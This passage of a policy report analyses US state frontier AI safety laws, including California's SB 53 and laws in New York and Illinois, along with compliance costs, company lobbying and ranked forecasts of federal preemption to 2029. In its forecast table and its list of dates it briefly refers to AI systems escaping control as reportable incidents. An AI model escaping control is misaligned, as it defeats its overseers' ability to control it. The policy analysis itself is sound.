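Outsiders also cannot tell whether companies have reported other incidents, because the reports are confidential and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

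Some basic decisions about enforcing SB 53 were still open a year after it passed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law, lists among them how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. It also calls for California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom had ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and the recommendations that followed in November include wider incident reporting.

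### One framework for California and Europe

The European Union's AI Act also regulates the most powerful models. Developers can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. OpenAI uses one public document as its framework for both the European code and California's SB 53. The document defines serious harm with California's figures for deaths and damage, but it also covers the manipulation of public opinion, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. OpenAI's report on each model for the European code also serves as its transparency report in California.

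Other companies also seem to have combined the two sets of rules. Anthropic's compliance framework repeats California's requirements on revisions almost word for word and adds a list of changes. xAI's June revision uses the European term "systemic risk".

There is therefore a national default for frameworks and model reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. There is no public sign that any developer trains or releases a different frontier model for California, and the first section's cost comparison would predict that none does. Because a framework describes how a company manages a model used everywhere, writing a separate version for each state would add work and save almost nothing.

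California's role in creating this default is less clear. Many of these policies are older than SB 53, and OpenAI published its new framework months after the California deadline, as European enforcement was approaching. California contributed more clearly by requiring developers to make the documents public, apart from redactions. European rules require disclosure to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and OpenAI describes its public framework as only a summary of the one it maintains for the EU.

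The protection a company promises can still depend on location, even when it covers two laws in one document. Under the European code, OpenAI commits to a plan for fixing any failure to follow its framework, but it makes no matching commitment for California.

### What compliance costs

Independent estimates of SB 53's cost to developers are hard to find. The cost is probably small for companies that already published detailed reports on their models. Davis Wright Tremaine expected those reports to satisfy the transparency requirement if they contained the required information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

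If a large developer needed 20 extra staff to comply, at $500,000 each, the cost would be $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion, so the cost as a share of revenue is highest for companies just above the revenue threshold. The Illinois audit will add to the cost from 2028, while New York's paperwork should add less because a company can reuse its California framework.

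A developer below the threshold does not need a framework. If its shorter transparency reports and incident procedures took two staff at the same salary, they would cost $1 million a year, or 1% of a $100 million training run. Most start-ups do not train frontier models and would pay nothing. Hodan Omaar of ITIF, the think tank that estimated the cost of state privacy laws, is more worried about the number of state laws. She told CIO Dive that a more entrenched patchwork would make it harder for Congress to pass a coherent national framework.

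### What companies asked legislators to do

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. According to Tech Policy Press, when Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, but neither company openly endorsed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Google DeepMind had opposed SB 1047, and an industry group with ties to Google opposed New York's RAISE Act.

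OpenAI's position has changed the most. Its leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in June 2026 the company proposed writing the main state laws, including the Illinois bill still awaiting the governor's signature, into federal law and then preempting the states. OpenAI calls this plan "reverse federalism" (quoted in Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan fits Bradford's observation that companies that have adjusted to a strict rule often want their own government to adopt it for everyone.

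After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that tougher rules would protect OpenAI from competitors. This is not much of a concern while the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become more serious if California set baseline standards for all AI developers, as the November recommendations propose.

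Anthropic has said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's policy proposals. Even then, it would limit preemption to specific subjects such as testing for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators. How much this condition protects state laws depends on how strict Anthropic's proposals are. Critics thought the draft federal bill that leaked in October was too weak.

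Companies and their employees have also put money into elections, not always on the same side. Around the time SB 53 became law, Meta launched an effort to back candidates who shared its views on AI regulation, CIO Dive reported. Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, ran in 2026 for the House seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. Mission Local reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had supported him with hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, so the employees' support doesn't reliably show what the company wanted.

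## From 2027: likely paths for state AI safety law

Every state eventually passed a breach notification law, and 23 have passed a comprehensive privacy law. Congress has not replaced either set with a federal law. Over the next two years, frontier AI law will most likely follow the same course, with more states copying California's act and Congress still failing to agree on a national one. But frontier AI differs from breaches and privacy in several ways, most of which make federal action more likely.

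### How well the older laws predict this one

| | Breach notification | Privacy | Frontier AI safety | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Almost any that holds personal data | Those above a size or data threshold | About five to eight large developers | Federal deals are easier to reach but less urgent |
| Can the product vary by state? | Yes, letter by letter | Partly | Hardly at all | A strict state rule would bring strong pressure for preemption |
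| Visibility of harm | A letter to each victim | Mostly hidden | Near misses mostly hidden; a disaster would be obvious | Sudden change is more likely |
| Federal security interest | Small, outside critical infrastructure | Small | Large | Federal action is more likely, especially by the president |
| Pace of the technology | Slow enough for wording from 2002 to last | Moderate | Very fast | Amendments and agreements have an advantage over detailed statutes |

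In 2006, rival House committees represented different industries on breach notification, and neither would compromise. Agreement on a federal law may be easier to reach for AI, since the president could gather the leaders of the main AI companies in one room in September 2026. But there may also be less pressure for one. State AI safety laws cover so few companies that hardly any small businesses can complain about a patchwork of rules, and a company earning billions can afford to file three similar reports.

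The second row matters more if state duties get heavier. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) argues that model development has the strongest case for federal rules of any part of AI, because a model is expensive to develop, cheap to serve to each extra customer and much the same everywhere. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* goes further and rejects comparisons with older state regulation, saying AI is nothing like "pencils and pork bellies". That objection, like Frazier's argument about interstate commerce, is stronger against rules on training or release than against the disclosure duties in the three state laws.

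Congress has passed laws in response to accidents before. It created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 after a series of fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, and reactor accidents in Idaho and Michigan in the 1960s helped lead to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A comparable AI disaster could, within weeks, make Congress's slow record on breach and privacy bills irrelevant to how it handles AI.

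Security concerns already give the White House a reason to act on AI that it never had with breach notification. CSIS traces this change to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release, then settled for voluntary sharing. On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

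AI develops quickly, which favours whoever can change the rules fastest. California's privacy agency took so long to write its rules on automated decisions that AI had overtaken much of their original scope, according to the law firm Constangy's *Back to the Future, Part II*. A threshold of 10^26 operations could become outdated too. New York's new office can adjust duties by rule, while Congress would have to pass another statute.

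Several writers expect state AI law to develop as privacy law did. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told Tech Brew that every state would eventually have its own slightly different privacy law and that AI law could follow the same pattern. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* describes the same unresolved argument over whether federal law should set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Constangy accepts the parallel but notes that privacy laws came to cover a common list of subjects, whereas AI bills differ even on which systems to regulate. That is true of state AI bills in general, but the three frontier laws have shared their main definitions from the start, so the privacy comparison fits them better than it fits AI law as a whole.

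### Base rates

| | Breach notification | Privacy | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state law | September 2002 | June 2018 | September 2025 |
| Time to the third | Under 3 years | 3 years | 9 months |
| Time to the tenth | About 3 years | 5 years | Not reached after 14 months |
| Time to the last | Between 15 and 16 years | Not reached: 23 states after 8 years | Not reached: 3 states |
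| General federal bills and drafts | At least 12 | At least 5 | At least 6, counting revisions |
| Became law | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is fairer to count failures by Congress than by bill, because sponsors often reintroduce the same bill, which exaggerates the failure rate. Each Congress lasts two years, and none of the 11 from 2005 to 2026 passed a general breach or privacy law. The previous Congress passed the spam and credit reporting acts while facing a deadline. One Congress in 12 therefore succeeded, or about 8%.

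State bills pass slightly more often. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, state legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight. Most had nothing to do with frontier models.

These rates are only a rough guide, partly because of how the cases were chosen. Breach notification and privacy are well known as subjects where the states acted and Congress did not. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked mainly at technologies where Congress did step in, including aircraft, food labels and car emissions, and a base rate taken from their list would be close to 100%. The three histories are also not independent, since many of the same legislators and lobbyists took part in more than one. The speed of the first three AI laws may be weak evidence about the next ten, because legislators in all three states were already working on the subject in early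 2025.

For the Congress that begins in January 2027, 8% is probably too low. A chance of about one in three that some federal frontier AI statute passes by January 2029 seems reasonable. Leading developers have proposed federal laws, the new majority wants one passed, and the White House already asks for outside audits. The estimate is no higher because the parties still disagree about preemption and have no deadline to resolve it.

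### What others have predicted

Some earlier forecasts can already be checked. In July 2025, Tech Brew's *What to expect from state AI bills* reported that experts thought a surge of state laws might follow the failed moratorium, and two more states have since joined California in passing frontier AI laws. While Congress was considering a moratorium for the 2025 defence bill, LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that a deal on preemption might be possible but that most likely "nothing will come of this opportunity". So far it has been right. Constangy expected Colorado's AI Act to be a model for other states, but Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

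Newer forecasts mostly predict more activity but are less certain about results. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts a dramatic increase in state and federal legislation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the threat of a presidential veto will push Congress towards a law with light requirements.

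Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best opportunity for AI legislation will come right after the midterms, before the next primaries. That would leave roughly a year, which is short by the standards of the breach and privacy bills.

### Five paths, ranked

The chances in the table are rough judgements for the period to January 2029, when President Trump's term ends. They add up to more than 100% because states can keep legislating no matter what the White House does.

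| Path | Rough chance | What a large frontier developer would do differently |
|---|---|---|
| At least one more state copies the template, and at least one of the first three tightens it | 75% | Design its procedures around the strictest state, with 72-hour reports, a yearly audit and perhaps reports of escapes that hurt nobody |
| Executive agreements stand in for a federal statute | 50% | Keep an outside auditor and share models before release, while still obeying state law |
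| Congress sets a federal floor | 20% | Allow time for federal evaluation, and perhaps approval, before each release, and keep filing with the states |
| Congress adopts the template as a ceiling | 10% | Replace its state filings with one federal framework, one reporting channel and federally licensed auditors |
| Congress sets a weak ceiling | Under 5% | Stop its state filings and the Illinois audit, and publish only what Europe, customers or investors demand |

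### More states copy the template and tighten it

Breach notification and privacy law both followed this path. Most states amended their breach laws after passing them, and even Virginia has tightened its privacy law. This path requires only willing legislatures and companies that do not fight very hard.

The elections have made more legislatures willing to pass AI safety laws. National Journal's *State Democrats’ plans, promises, and pitfalls for a new session* (2026) reports new Democratic majorities in several states. Michigan and Massachusetts are obvious candidates to do so because both have frontier AI bills pending. Michigan's bill would require audits, while the Massachusetts bill would instead require developers to say whether they had used outside evaluators.

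The existing laws are likely to get stricter too. California's November recommendations include wider incident reporting, which would address the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed. *September 23, 2026* (Washington Policy Review, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom has also announced a "kill switch" initiative. CSIS had found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, so reviving it would be a change of direction.

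Eighteen states are certain to have a new governor in 2027, including Michigan and California, where Newsom leaves office in January, according to the American Staffing Association's *2026 Midterm Elections Likely to Influence Legislative Agendas*. CSIS found that strict state bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice passed. Requirements for broader incident reports and audits are therefore more likely than a ban on releasing dangerous models.

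States may need to strengthen enforcement as much as the duties themselves. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told Tech Brew that because attorneys general lack resources, big companies treat the small risk of a privacy lawsuit from them as a cost of doing business. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to worry a frontier developer any more than that risk worries those companies.

Complying with another exact copy of California's law costs a developer very little. A single new duty in one state can cost much more, because it may change how the company handles a model it offers everywhere. Even choosing an auditor takes planning. Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Accenture, a consulting firm, might therefore not qualify to audit Anthropic there, because the two companies announced a $1 billion partnership on frontier AI evaluation in September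 2026 (Washington Policy Review, *September 18, 2026*, 2026).

### The White House relies on agreements

The White House accord of 29 September, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has four points, which focus on independent audits and internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that President Trump presented it as a way for companies to police themselves.

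On 3 December the administration's task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, though the accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor). Besides the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, the companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). If they keep to that schedule, they will have hired outside auditors a year before the Illinois audit duty begins.

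Earlier promises of this kind have not lasted well. In 2024, 20 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, but several developers have since weakened their pledges to pause. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office. An agreement works as long as the president keeps pressing for it and the companies want his goodwill. It also does not cover companies that do not sign, and Microsoft is not on Duball's list of signatories.

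Like the December 2025 order, the accord cannot override state law. EPIC contends that no president or agency can override it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September complained, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI, that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

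This path ranks second mainly because it is already under way and needs no votes. It would end if Congress passed a frontier statute, or if either the companies or the president lost interest. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match their state law duties and what they are telling Congress and attorneys general. It also expects the new Congress to investigate how companies test their models and what financial ties they have to the administration.

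### Congress sets a federal floor

Congress could pass a narrow AI act, such as one giving the federal government power to halt a dangerous model in an emergency, and leave state law alone. The closest precedents are the narrow federal breach rules. Congress required hospitals to notify patients, and separately required power and water companies to report attacks, without replacing the general state laws. Such an AI provision could go in the defence bill, which Congress passes every year.

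A broader federal floor would be harder to pass. WilmerHale's mid-November count gave Democrats 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with a few races undecided. They would need five Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If the president vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators.

Congress might pass a law that leaves stricter state laws in place, since the three leading bills all do so and one has a Republican sponsor. Since March, however, the White House has been asking Congress to preempt state AI laws. The president might still accept a bill that resembled what his task force already does, especially if it dealt mainly with national security.

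A strong federal floor would change a developer's schedule more than its paperwork. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, and note that critics blame both the commission and the federal drug regulator for slowing innovation. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of it would not apply until the end of 2028.

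### Congress turns the template into a ceiling

Car emissions regulation is the best precedent. In the early 1960s, when only California limited emissions, manufacturers argued that California was a special case and other states didn't need to follow. They asked for a national standard once New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California apply for a waiver. Manufacturers found they could accept two standards, but not more.

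Nutrition labeling law followed a similar course in the late 1980s. Food companies wanted preemption, while state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. The compromise was a strict federal standard that states could enforce but not change.

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from cases like these that preemption usually passes when companies fear additional state rules more than any single federal rule. The best time to pass it is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. State frontier AI laws have not quite reached that point, since the three laws barely conflict and a developer can comply with all of them using one framework.

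The bargain, in which Congress would adopt the state rules and preempt the states, still has supporters. OpenAI wants it, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party. But Democrats will control both chambers from January and can wait for a president who might sign a law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further. Companies also face no deadline after which inaction by Congress would hurt them much.

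California could create such a date by passing a law that required companies to get approval before releasing a model, or to build in a shutdown mechanism they thought unworkable. As the January 2004 deadline did for spam legislation, the law's effective date would put pressure on the federal debate, and developers would have a strong reason to accept strict federal duties in return for preemption. A compromise like the one on car emissions, with a waiver for California, might also attract some Democrats.

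The order of the floor and the ceiling is the least certain part of this ranking. The president is more likely to sign a broad law if it includes preemption. The floor still ranks higher because a narrow law without preemption would be easier to pass, and the people who will control the agenda in Congress currently favour one.

### Congress sets a weak ceiling

In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that banned state labelling rules and replaced them with a far weaker standard. No other state had such a law in force, but about half were considering one.

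Fu and Phillips-Robins draw three conditions from that case. One state must have an unusual rule, the rule must be bad, and it must have a real chance of becoming the national standard. California's AI law meets only the last condition. Two other large states have copied it, and major developers were already doing much of what it requires. Experts also do not agree about the risks of frontier AI, whereas they broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no extra risk.

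A simple moratorium would also face a legal problem. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating on a subject unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. A weak ceiling would therefore need to include at least some federal duties.

Politics is an even bigger obstacle to preemption. Even before the elections, Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, called preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology, with Republican governors defending their states' laws against the White House. According to the Center for American Progress, when Senator Blackburn abandoned her 2025 compromise, she said Congress could not block state protections until it had passed federal protections for children's safety and privacy. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. With Democrats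 in control of both chambers from 2027, a weak federal ceiling on state laws would probably have to pass in the last weeks of 2026 or wait until 2029.

### Dates that would change the ranking

| Date | Event | What would matter |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for hiring auditors under the White House accord | If a company missed it without consequences, agreements would look weaker |
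| 1 January 2027 | New York's act and incident reporting in Illinois take effect | New York's office could soon propose rules that go beyond the template |
| Early January 2027 | A new Congress meets, and unpassed bills lapse | A new FRONTIER Act with Republican sponsors and a preemption clause would raise the chance of a ceiling |
| January 2027 | The accord's dates for control standards and board reviews | Published standards would be easier for outsiders to check |
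| 2027 | California's first annual summary of incident reports | If it showed almost no incidents after a year of public escapes, legislators would have a reason to widen the definition |
| 2027 | State legislative sessions | A law in a Republican-led state would make the template harder to override; a strict release rule in California would make companies push harder for preemption |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois framework and audit duties begin | A critical audit could lead other states to copy the requirement |
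| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin | Leicht's window for federal legislation closes |

The new Congress is the most informative of these events because its committee leaders will have to decide early whether to offer preemption. The Illinois audits may matter more in the long run because they will be the first reports required by state law from outsiders on whether a developer followed its own framework.

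If an appeals court ruled that states cannot make developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, the template would lose one of its main parts, and other states might wait before copying it. A serious accident would probably lead to stricter state and federal laws. It is harder to predict whether Congress would then let states keep regulating, because it put federal agencies in charge after the crashes and reactor accidents of the last century.
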